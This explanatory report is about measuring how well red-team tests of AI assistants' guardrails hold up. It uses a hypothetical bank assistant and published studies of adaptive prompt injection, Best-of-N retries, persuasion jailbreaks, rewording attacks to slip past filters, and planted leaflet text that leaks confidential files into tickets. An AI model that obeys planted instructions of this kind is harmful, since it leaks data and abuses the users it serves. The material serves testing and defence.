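If repeats of a wording always gave the same outcome, a clean test would contain only 120 separate trials, and the limit would be 2.5% instead of 0.5%. The actual limit is normally between the two. The standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 attempts count as 200, and the limit is 1.5%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from wording to wording and gives a limit of about 1.1%.

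A published report can leave out the data a reader needs to make this correction. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four prompts out of 328 produced a harmful reply, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers drew five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card omits how many of those were harmful, so nobody outside the company can work out the rate per reply, which is the rate users experience.

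Testers who adapt create a larger problem. A tester who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial in Kaur's terms, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. A second trial would require a different tester to start from scratch. If the question is whether another team could break the assistant in a week, one clean week is one trial, and the zero-success formula puts the chance below 95%, which is almost no information. Five clean weeks by five separate teams would put it below 45%.

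The bank's testers avoided that difficulty by fixing their wordings before scoring began. The limit therefore covers only attacks of the sort they wrote, sent without revision. A real attacker can revise, and may also start with a different kind of attack. The testers worked only in English, and 600 failed attempts in English set no limit on the success rate of attempts in Polish. Kaur proves the general point with an extreme case in which the harmful inputs are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all of what the system receives in use, so it could produce a clean test result and still fail constantly.

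More careful statistics don't remove this gap. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method for choosing a guardrail's instructions that comes with a mathematical certificate on its error rate. According to the paper, a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judging model can invalidate the certificate. It also doesn't cover attackers who adapt, including those who send many variations until one works.

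### Estimating what the testers missed

When a test does find flaws, how often each kind turned up gives a hint of what remains. Biologists who catch insects in a forest face the same problem. If most species in the nets turn up many times, few are probably left to find, but if many turn up only once, the next catch may well bring a new one. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next draw is a new kind is about equal to the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of draws.

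This is because a draw would have been new to the rest of the sample only if no other draw was of the same kind. The share of these one-offs is therefore the share of draws that would have been discoveries had they come last.

Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzing. A fuzzer ran against libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and recorded which path through the code each input took. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had been taken exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had been taken exactly once, and the chance was 0.8 in a million. The program had not crashed, but a new kind of crash would count as a discovery, so the chance that the next input would cause one could not be greater than the chance of any new discovery.

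At the bank, one of the three findings rests on a single success, so the estimated chance that the next similar attempt would produce a new finding is 1/600, or 0.17%. If the testers count successful wordings instead of findings, the estimate is at least 0.67%, because at least four wordings worked exactly once. The estimate depends on what counts as the same discovery, so the testers would need to decide that before they look at the results.

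The margin of error is a worse problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound, proved by McAllester and Ortiz, on how far the estimate can be from the true value. For 600 attempts at 95% confidence, the bound is about 21 percentage points either way, far larger than an estimate of 0.17%. The bound is conservative because it has to hold for every possible distribution, but narrowing it to one percentage point would still take roughly a quarter of a million attempts.

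A clean test makes the calculation simpler but no more informative, because the estimate is based on one-off failures and is zero when there are none. Fuzzing avoids this problem by counting paths through a program, which exist whether or not anything fails. Testers of an AI assistant have no comparable list of paths through a language model.

A newer method gives tighter limits. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a betting game. In each session, an imaginary gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold. The gambler gains money when no new kind appears and loses money when one does. Once the gambler has enough money, the testers can claim that the chance is below the threshold. Unlike limits from the ordinary formulas, this one remains valid whenever the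 testers choose to look at it, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough.

Li and colleagues tried their method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. At the start, the chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure was about 15%. Showing that it had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, even with every failure correctly labelled. That is five times the number of attempts the bank has, and few owners would be happy with a 10% threshold. The guarantee also holds only if the test sessions come from the same mix of tasks as real use, or from a mix that differs in a known way, and nobody knows what mix of attacks a bank will face next year. Li and colleagues add that no sampling method can limit the damage from extremely rare and extremely severe failures.

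Many fuzzers adapt by building new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so the chance of finding a particular error rises as testing continues. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that standard estimators such as Good-Turing then substantially understate the remaining risk. Reaching the safety level they report might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Human testers who learn how the assistant behaves during the week are adapting in the same way.

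The estimate is too high when one breakthrough brings several discoveries. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a rarely visited branch. When the hundredth input finally enters the branch, the number of one-offs jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one one-off, which raises the estimate in the example only from 0.02 to 0.03. At the bank, a tester who persuaded the assistant that they worked in HR might get a salary, a case file and the managers' guidance in the same hour, and should count that as one discovery.

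Even a perfect estimate would describe only what the same testers would find if they kept testing. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and tools no more efficient, finds something the assessor missed. It does not cover an attacker with better tools or more time.

### Comparing two teams

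If the bank hired a second firm to test the same copy without seeing the first report, the overlap between the two lists would give another estimate. The method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains it with frogs. Someone catches 41 frogs in a pond, bands them and lets them go. A week later, they catch 62 and find that six have bands. This suggests that about six in 62 of all the frogs are banded, so the pond holds 41 × 62 / 6, or roughly 424.

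Suppose one team reports eight weaknesses and another reports six, with three on both lists. The second team found three-eighths of the first team's weaknesses. If it found the same share of all the weaknesses, the total is 6 ÷ (3/8) = 16. The teams found 11 different weaknesses between them, so about five would remain undiscovered.

That estimate rests on three shared findings, and it moves a long way if the overlap changes by one.

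| Findings on both lists | Different weaknesses found | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Geer also recommends a correction for small samples, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. The estimated total becomes 9 × 7 / 4 − 1 = 14.75, which means three or four missed weaknesses instead of five.

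The formula also assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose an assistant has ten easy weaknesses, which each team has a 60% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, which each team has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 6.5 weaknesses, and 3.6 of them are on both lists, nearly all easy. The formula then gives a total of about 12, so the teams would seem to have missed about two weaknesses when they had really missed about eleven.

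Software engineers have tried using capture-recapture to estimate how many mistakes remain after people inspect code and documents. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated six versions of the method and found that the small-sample correction worked best. Using it to decide whether to inspect a document again beat the usual practice of not reinspecting. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates are substantially too low. Both results can be true because deciding whether to inspect again takes less accuracy than estimating how many mistakes remain.

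The teams also have to work independently. Two firms that use the same attack tools, or have the same language model write their attacks, will tend to find and miss the same things, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Firms that agree to divide the work will overlap less, which raises the estimate. Geer proposed three or more independent penetration tests of the same target as the most direct way to start measuring undiscovered flaws, but knew of nobody who had used these techniques on them.

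A learned guardrail may have no fixed total of weaknesses to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) finds no reason to believe that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is limited in practice, even in ordinary software. If every wording that gets past a refusal counts as a separate weakness, an assistant has more of them than anyone could list. Counting by consequence and route, such as "a supplier's leaflet can plant a false payroll link", gives a list short enough for estimating a total to make sense. But a finding defined so broadly can stay on the list after the owner has blocked every wording the testers used.

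## How success grows with the attacker's effort

The bank's two testers spent 40 hours attacking the assistant and made 50 attempts at each goal. An employee with a grudge could keep trying for months, and a criminal group could bring more people and better tools. Researchers have measured part of the effect of that extra effort by attacking the same guardrails with more tries, more time and more freedom to change the attack.

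### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

An attacker writes a fixed attack in advance and never revises it. An adaptive attacker watches how the guardrail responds and changes the attack accordingly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to let almost nothing through. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

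Part of the study used a simulated office, where an assistant handles messages, files and bookings that may contain planted instructions. The fixed attack was a standard planted message that comes with the simulation. In the adaptive attack, a language model kept rewriting the planted text based on earlier results, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The table covers two of the models, and its last column leaves out scenarios where the adaptive attack never succeeded.

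| Model | Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
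| GPT-5 Mini | PromptGuard filter | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard filter | 0% | 49% | 82 |

The results for GPT-5 Mini are the most likely to mislead a buyer. The fixed attack never worked on it, so a tester who only replayed that attack would have reported a clean result for a model with no added defence. Spotlighting, the Microsoft technique of marking outside text, helped this model but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard helped both, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

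These attackers had advantages that an outsider might lack, such as seeing a filter's confidence score when they attacked it. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time to check for planted instructions, the adaptive attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attackers knew nothing about the defence and in 95% when they had full knowledge of it. This difference supports letting testers read the system prompt and the logs.

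People did better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in a contest with cash prizes, and together they broke all 29 scenarios that both groups attacked, while the search broke 69%. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier contests, including one by Zou and colleagues in 2025, as further evidence that expert humans routinely outdo automated attacks. But the best individual who tried all 29 scenarios broke only 75% of them. A commissioned test is much more like that one person's attempt than the whole contest, so even a very good tester could have found no problem in about a quarter of the scenarios that somebody else broke.

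The crowd also broke scenarios with a low success rate per submission. In one, only 0.3% of submissions against a defended GPT-5 Mini worked. If the bank's assistant had that rate on one goal, and attempts were independent, there would be an 86% chance that 50 attempts would all fail.

Newer models resist fixed attacks even better, which makes those attacks even less useful as evidence. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that requests in fixed disguises succeeded in 0.04% of roughly 50,000 attempts on Claude Fable 5 and in 0.17% on Claude Opus 4.8. Persuasively worded requests, each sent once without any feedback, succeeded in 0.42% and 3.00% of attempts, respectively. On Claude Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded in 7.63% of attempts, within one percentage point of the rate for an attack that searches for better wordings as it goes. If a tester made 600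 independent attempts on Fable 5, the chance that none would succeed is 79% with fixed disguises and 8% with persuasion, though the report would list 600 attempts in both cases.

Success depends on the attacker's goal as well as the method. *SIR* (2026) tested a self-improving attack on agents that operate a computer, with 50 cases on each of three models. Attempts to steal data worked in one case out of five on Claude 4.6 and one out of ten on Claude 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Attempts to delete or tamper with files succeeded more often on all three. The rates are rough because the 50 cases were spread over seven categories, but a single average would have hidden the difference between goals.

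Some guardrails fail even when the attacker makes no special effort. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources and ran them, unadapted, against six published defences on six open models. A filter that detects statistically odd text flagged none of the 3,000 attempts it examined, because the prompts were ordinary fluent English. A monitor that checks whole conversations raised no alert during 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. Replaying public attacks is therefore still worth an hour of a tester's time.

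Nasr and colleagues did not run their adaptive attack on systems that decide which tools to call before they read any outside text. Planted text cannot add a call in these systems, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers note that such designs suit only some tasks and make an assistant noticeably less useful. Where an owner can accept that loss, extra effort does not help an attacker add calls through planted text, as with other fixed controls.

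### More tries at the same goal

An attacker can gain by repeating an attack, even without learning from earlier tries, because a trained guardrail may answer differently each time. In this technique, called Best-of-N, the attacker makes N tries and needs only one to work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests, against several defences on four open models. On one of the models, a defence called SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries and a separate filter stopped 95.6%. After 100 tries per request, 12 of the 100 requests had got past SAGE at least once and 10 had got past the filter. SAGE let through about one-twentieth as many tries as the filter but protected no more of the requests, although a difference of two requests is too small to rank the defences.

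The researchers trace this to how SAGE works. It asks the model to judge a request and answer it in a single reply, so every retry gives the attacker a new judgement as well as a new answer. When they removed the randomness from the model's replies, the number of requests that got past SAGE fell from 12 to 0. For a similar defence, in which a separate model judges the request without randomness, the number fell only from 21 to 17. For an owner, this suggests keeping the judging separate from the answering, though the study did not measure the delay, expense or extra refusals of harmless requests that this might cause.

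Its counts also depend on whether a response must be useful to an attacker to count as a success. On another model, 67 of the 100 requests got past SAGE at least once, but only 24 produced detail an attacker could use.

Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in their early runs that could easily occur in a commissioned test. They had set the model to answer without randomness, and one of their attacks used the same text every time, so its 100 tries were one try repeated. They recommend counting how many different replies each request receives. At the bank, where the testers send each wording five times, five identical replies would be a reason to count that wording as one attempt.

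### Predicting the thousandth try

Few owners will pay for 1,000 tries at every goal, so it would help to predict the result from fewer. A simple method is to measure the share of tries that worked for each goal and assume that it stays constant. But a goal with a true success rate of 1 in 500 will usually show no successes in 100 tries, so the method predicts that the attacker will never achieve it. Because attackers do achieve goals like this with more tries, the prediction is too low.

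Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead treat the success rates of all the goals as draws from one distribution, the beta distribution, and estimate its shape from all the results together. Let *A*(*n*) be the share of goals achieved within *n* tries each. Their prediction for a larger number of tries *N* is

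*A*(*N*) ≈ 1 − [1 − *A*(*n*)] × (*n*/*N*)^α.

The term in square brackets is the share of goals the attacker has not achieved after *n* tries, and the last factor reduces that share as the attacker keeps trying. The exponent α depends on how many goals have success rates close to zero. If many do, α is small and further tries achieve little.

The researchers tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the simple method. In one case the true share was 93%, and the simple method predicted 77%. They also found that an attack that did worse than another on the first try could do better by the fifteenth, so a ranking from a short test may not hold for a longer one.

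The bank has too few data for this method. Its testers achieved 3 of 12 goals in 50 tries each, which fits values of α ranging at least from 0.05 to 0.5. With 1,000 tries at each goal, an attacker would achieve about 4 of the 12 if α is 0.05 and about 10 if it is 0.5. More tries at the same 12 goals would narrow the range somewhat, and adding goals would also help because α describes how goals differ. Feng and colleagues found that the error rose only from 1.7 to 2.9 points when they cut the number of requests from 159 to 40. Their predictions hold only for the same kind of goal, attack, model and judge, and an attacker who adapts changes at least one of these.

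Contests give a rough idea of how many tries an adaptive attacker needs. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a prompt-injection challenge, teams that eventually got past a text classifier averaged 89 submissions before their first success. The average was 159 for a second kind of detector and 506 for a language model acting as the judge. The spread was much larger than the averages, so a few teams needed thousands of submissions and many needed far fewer than average. The bank's 50 attempts per goal are about a tenth of the average for the language-model judge, the strongest of these detectors.

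### Time to the first jailbreak

Two assistants can have the same final attack success rate even if one took much more work to break. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) measure this work with a method from medical statistics, used for studies that end while some patients are still alive. They record which strategy first achieved each harmful goal, up to a limit of ten strategies with ten messages each. If all ten strategies fail, they record the goal as not yet achieved, because a later strategy might have succeeded.

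A discovery curve shows the share of goals the attacker has achieved after trying one strategy, two strategies, and so on up to ten. The researchers also add the ten shares into one number. If half the goals are achieved with the first strategy and no others are achieved later, the sum is 5. If the same half are achieved only with the tenth strategy, the sum is 0.5, although the attack success rate is 50% in both cases.

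Allowing several strategies and several messages made attacks much more effective in their tests on AI agents. With single prompts, the open model Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 out of 100 on a measure of how much of the harmful tasks it carried out. It scored 67.8 with five strategies and 72.7 with ten, so most of the gain came within the first five. The study also tested attacks in six languages other than English, while the bank's testers left out questions in other languages. Attacks did not consistently work better in languages with less training material, contrary to what several studies of chatbots had found. That makes the bank's omission less worrying, but the study's agents and tasks were different from the bank's.

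A test that uses only single messages can rank assistants in the wrong order. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, and got a different ranking from each.

### Thirty-four models in the role of a bank's assistant

TELUS Digital (2026) ran the large test most like the imaginary bank's. It gave 34 models from ten providers the role of a bank's AI assistant, told them which topics they could and couldn't help with, and ran more than 620,000 attack simulations. Attack success rates ranged from 1.3% to 93%. Attacks succeeded 19.9% of the time against models that reason before answering and 55.1% of the time against the others. According to TELUS Digital's *620,000 AI attacks*, attack success rates were below 5% for ten models and above 40% for most of the models popular in production,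 and small models failed 86% of the time.

The company describes a set of 750 attacks. If every model faced all of them, 620,000 simulations would mean about 24 tries per attack on each model, far more than a commissioned test usually allows. Bret Kinsella, who runs the TELUS Digital unit responsible, said some models blocked an attack nine times and failed on the tenth. The bank's five repeats would miss an attack that works on one try in ten 59% of the time. The published rates are averages over all tries, so they don't show how quickly each model fails under repeated tries.

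There are reasons to be cautious about the figures. TELUS Digital sells automated attack testing, and it counted a reply as a failure if the model refused but then discussed the subject, which gives higher rates than a stricter definition of success would. It also tested models with instructions, not a working assistant with a bank's documents, permissions and filters. The test is good evidence that the choice of model matters a great deal, but weaker evidence of how often any particular bank's assistant would fail.

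### A guardrail that took 1,700 hours to dent

The strongest published evidence that a learned guardrail can take a lot of effort to break comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five of the eight answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

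| Version of the guardrail | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

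Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the filter would have refused only 0.05% of requests.

A single vulnerability is weak evidence for ranking the versions. If the production version had been just as weak as the oldest one, testers would still have found one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that these guardrails are hard to break is much stronger than the evidence that each version improved on the last.

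Hours and attempts don't fully explain success either. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the third version in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The experts' skill evidently made up for a very large number of tries.

The bank would have learned almost nothing from its test about a guardrail like the production version. If testers found vulnerabilities at a steady rate of one per 1,736 hours, 40 hours of attack would have about a 2% chance of finding one.

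A typical company assistant differs from these protected models in several ways. Few honest customers need detailed answers about nerve agents, so a filter can be strict about the subject without annoying many people. At the bank, an HR adviser is allowed to ask about a salary that a colleague may not see, and the wording of their requests can be identical, so only the permission check can tell them apart. An attack on Anthropic's filter had to work on most of the questions to count as a success, whereas one leaked grievance file is a serious incident for a bank. The tests also covered users who attack the model themselves, not instructions planted in a leaflet.

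The production version also uses signals from inside the model, which a bank that rents its model normally cannot read. Renting a model with this protection gives the bank a good barrier against questions about weapons but no particular protection against a false payroll link.

Google's experience suggests that how well these filters work depends on the subject of the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes using similar internal signals to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble the everyday work of people who defend computer systems, so the filter has to be more lenient. The researchers helped Google put the method into production, but concluded that it does not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. A company's own rules about who may ask for what probably resemble this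 case more than the weapons case.

### What cheap attack tools change

Automated attackers are unreliable, which matters more to a tester than to a criminal. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four language models each attacked the same deliberately vulnerable system 100 times. The weaknesses were present in every run, so each failure was the attacker's. Gemini Flash-Lite broke into the database in 92% of its runs but downloaded files from the file server in only 32%. A small Qwen model broke into the database in 44% of its runs and downloaded files in 77%.

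A tester who runs Gemini Flash-Lite once has a 68% chance of missing the file server vulnerability. With ten runs, that chance falls to about 2% if the runs are independent. An attacker with a cheap tool and no deadline can keep running it, and so can a testing firm, provided that the contract pays for repeated runs and the report includes the number of runs.

Scripts have also reduced the effort each try takes. TELUS Digital says that its tool runs thousands of attacks in minutes, whereas the bank's testers planned one attempt every four minutes. The studies above mostly count tries rather than money, so they show that automation makes large numbers of tries practical, but not how much money an attacker saves. Automation doesn't make every attack quick or easy, though. The outsider who plants a leaflet never sees the assistant's reply and may have to wait weeks for somebody to ask about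 pensions. That attacker can rehearse on a rented copy of the same model, but has to guess at the bank's instructions and filters.

An owner can use the same arithmetic in defence. With a limit of 100 messages a day per account, an employee would need ten days for 1,000 tries, and the log would fill with refused requests that somebody could investigate. The limit makes the attack slower and easier to notice, even though each try is as likely to work as before, and this may help the bank more than a small improvement in the filter. Testers should therefore state whether they worked under the limit that real users face.

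### Recording the effort

Readers can compare the testers with a possible attacker only if the report describes how much effort the testers made. The bank's report might include these entries.

| What to record | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Hours | 40 tester-hours of attack, about 8 of them exploratory |
| Attempts | 600 scored attempts, 50 per goal; 230 exploratory messages, counted separately |
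| Skills | Two experienced web testers, one of whom had attacked language models before |
| Knowledge | System prompt, settings and logs; no source code |
| Tools | Names and versions of the scripts and attack-writing model; attacks that the model refused to write |
| Adaptation | Testers revised wordings during exploration and fixed them before scoring |
| Limits | Message limit switched off; input filter left on |
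| Order | When each finding first appeared, in hours of work and in attempts at that goal |

The entry on skills needs more than job titles, because "senior consultant" is little evidence that someone has broken a model like this one. A firm could also report how its testers performed, with the same tools and hours, against the kind of positive control Kaur recommends.

Testers often leave the order of their discoveries out of the report, although their logs contain it. Two teams might each report three findings from three days of attack, one having made all of them on the first morning and the other on the last afternoon. The second team was probably still learning how to attack the assistant when its time ran out, and an attacker with another week would be likely to find more.

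The testers should send the wordings for the scored attempts in random order, because otherwise the timing of a success depends only on the order they planned. At the bank, the confidential text reached a ticket on the 43rd of the 50 attempts at that goal. If the contract had paid for only 40 attempts per goal, the report would have shown no successes for that goal.

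## Repairs, retests and how long a result stays valid

The bank must now decide what to do about each of the report's three findings. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, tracks whether clients fix what its testers find and publishes the figures.

### What clients fix

Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, which announced the company's 2026 figures, reports that its testers rated 32% of their findings on AI systems as high risk, against 12% of findings across all the systems they tested. Clients had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, a lower share than for any other type of system. In Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025*, the share of high-risk AI findings fixed was 21%. For APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, the share fixed is 77.3%, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*.

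The 2026 figures come from the Cyentia Institute's independent analysis, *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which covers more than 16,500 tests of all kinds at nearly 3,000 organisations. But Cobalt's clients are not a random sample of companies, and Cobalt benefits commercially if AI systems look dangerous. The repair rate may also be low partly because Cobalt began testing language-model applications in 2022, so owners have probably had less time to fix the average AI finding than the average finding of other kinds. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because clients who did fix a serious AI finding typically took 36 days.

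A year earlier, repairs took 19 days. Cobalt thinks clients used to fix only the easy problems and have now started on the hard ones. That is plausible, but the figure would be the same if clients had become slower at easy repairs.

Many findings have little to do with the model. In Cobalt's AI tests from 2024, the most common finding was SQL injection, at 19.4%, and 9.7% were stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script that later runs in other users' browsers. Prompt injection accounted for 11.5% that year but was the most common finding in the 2026 data, at 37.6%, either because assistants have become more exposed to it or because testers now look harder for it. Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, attributes the low repair rate largely to weaknesses in the models, which clients' security teams often can't fix.

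### Repairs in code and repairs to the model's judgement

Two of Cobalt's anonymised cases show how repairs can differ. In one, testers got an AI tutor for students to discuss human reproduction, which its owner considered unsuitable for them. Cobalt recommended stricter input checks, better output filtering and a more resistant system prompt. In the other, testers used prompt injection to get personal data and database details out of a fraud-detection system. Cobalt recommended letting the model read only the data fields it needed. With that restriction, the fraud system can't reveal the excluded fields, but the tutor may still answer an unsuitable request that nobody anticipated.

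The bank can repair two of its three findings in code.

| Finding | Repair | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| False payroll link | The chat window shows only links to addresses on the bank's list | Fixed |
| Confidential text in a ticket | The ticket tool switches off once a restricted document enters the conversation | Fixed |
| Abuse about a colleague | A new line in the system prompt and a stricter filter on replies | Learned |

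The bank could have spent five minutes adding another line to the system prompt to try to stop the ticket leak. Switching off the tool takes longer to implement and annoys HR advisers who want to open a ticket about a restricted file, but the bank can check it by reading the code and testing each type of document.

Testers still need to attack a repair made in code. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing software with previously undisclosed flaws. The defending agent changed the source code in 117 rounds, and the attacker still won 115 of them. In one round a test confirmed that the original attack had stopped working, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. The rounds are not independent, because the same agents carried on from one to the next. A real attacker also often can't read the patch. Even so, the bank's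 link rule could fail just as easily if the programmer checks only that an address *contains* the bank's name, because an attacker can register an address that does.

The difference is that an engineer can find and correct that mistake once, for every link. With the abuse finding, the obvious repair is to block the wordings in the report, for example by telling the assistant not to write joke farewell speeches that insult people. An attacker can then ask for an insulting birthday poem instead. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase a request. Trained filters also become much less effective when the wording changes. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that the filter model LlamaGuard stopped 81.6% of unsafe requests, but only 57.5% when the requests arrived as jailbreaks. This weakness probably also explains why Brave and Perplexity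 could disagree in public about whether Perplexity had fixed Comet.

The bank also can't retrain the model, because it belongs to another company. It can report the problem to the provider, but the provider decides whether and when to act, and any fix will arrive as a new model version that must also be tested.

### When nobody can promise a complete repair

The British and German cybersecurity agencies have both warned owners not to expect a cure for prompt injection. In a December 2025 article for the NCSC, the British agency, David C doubts that anyone can fully prevent it. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

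Germany's BSI published its guide in November 2025. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes it as saying there is currently "no single bullet proof solution". This is weaker than the NCSC's claim because it leaves room for a combination of measures or a future discovery. But in a July 2023 warning, the BSI had already described indirect prompt injection as an "intrinsic vulnerability" of models built into applications, so the two agencies may not be far apart. Paganini (2025), in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, describes the BSI's countermeasures as making attacks harder or limiting the damage, without guaranteeing immunity.

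Both agencies therefore recommend restricting what the assistant can do. According to Hussain, in *BSI*, the German guide's suggested starting point includes limiting the actions a model can trigger to those its task requires. David C endorses a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A pension supplier can't open tickets at the bank, so the assistant shouldn't be able to open one while working with the supplier's leaflet. SRLabs argues that prompt injection needs three things to do damage: access to private data, outside text that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the leak, even if the model still follows the leaflet's instructions.

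Cutting permissions makes the assistant less useful. An employee who asks it to explain a leaflet and enrol them in the scheme would have to enrol themselves, or at least approve the enrolment. Tighter permissions also don't block everything an attacker might want. Text in a leaflet could still make the assistant leave a policy out of its answer, and permissions don't control whether it insults a colleague. David C accepts that some risk will remain and says that if an owner can't tolerate it, the task may not suit a language model.

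In a retest, testers should therefore try to show that a model steered by a leaflet can no longer open a ticket, because they are unlikely to be able to show that leaflets can no longer steer it.

### Retesting a learned guardrail

Three wordings got the assistant to abuse a colleague, and each worked once in five tries. The simplest retest would send each wording five more times, but even if every try failed, that would be weak evidence of a repair, because the testers singled out these three only because they happened to work. If all ten wordings for that goal had the same 6% chance per try, three successes in 50 tries would be the expected result, and there would be a 40% chance that all 15 repeats failed without any repair.

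For comparison, the testers therefore keep a copy of the assistant without the repair and send each of the three wordings 50 times to both copies, for 150 attempts per copy. At a 6% rate, the unrepaired copy should produce about nine successes. If the repaired copy produces none, the upper limit on its success rate for those wordings is about 2%. If the unrepaired copy produces almost none either, the retest can't show that the repair did anything. Small differences also prove little. With four successes on the unrepaired copy and one on the repaired copy, a repair with no effect would look at least that good 19% of the time.

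A retest should include new wordings of each attack, because repeating the old ones doesn't test whether the repair covers others. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes a good way to produce them. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each attack that kept its intent but avoided its telltale words. The researchers fixed the whole set before measuring anything, so that they could not adjust it to the results. The bank's testers should also keep their paraphrases away from whoever writes the repair.

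Next, the testers should try goals close to the original one. If the assistant no longer insults a named colleague in the chat window, it may still insult a whole team, or put the insult in a ticket. If the attack used planted text, the testers should also vary the route by which the text reaches the model. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) put identical malicious text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. Across 13 models, 44.9% of all pairs swapped places in the ranking when the text moved. A repair that works on one route is therefore weak evidence that it works on another.

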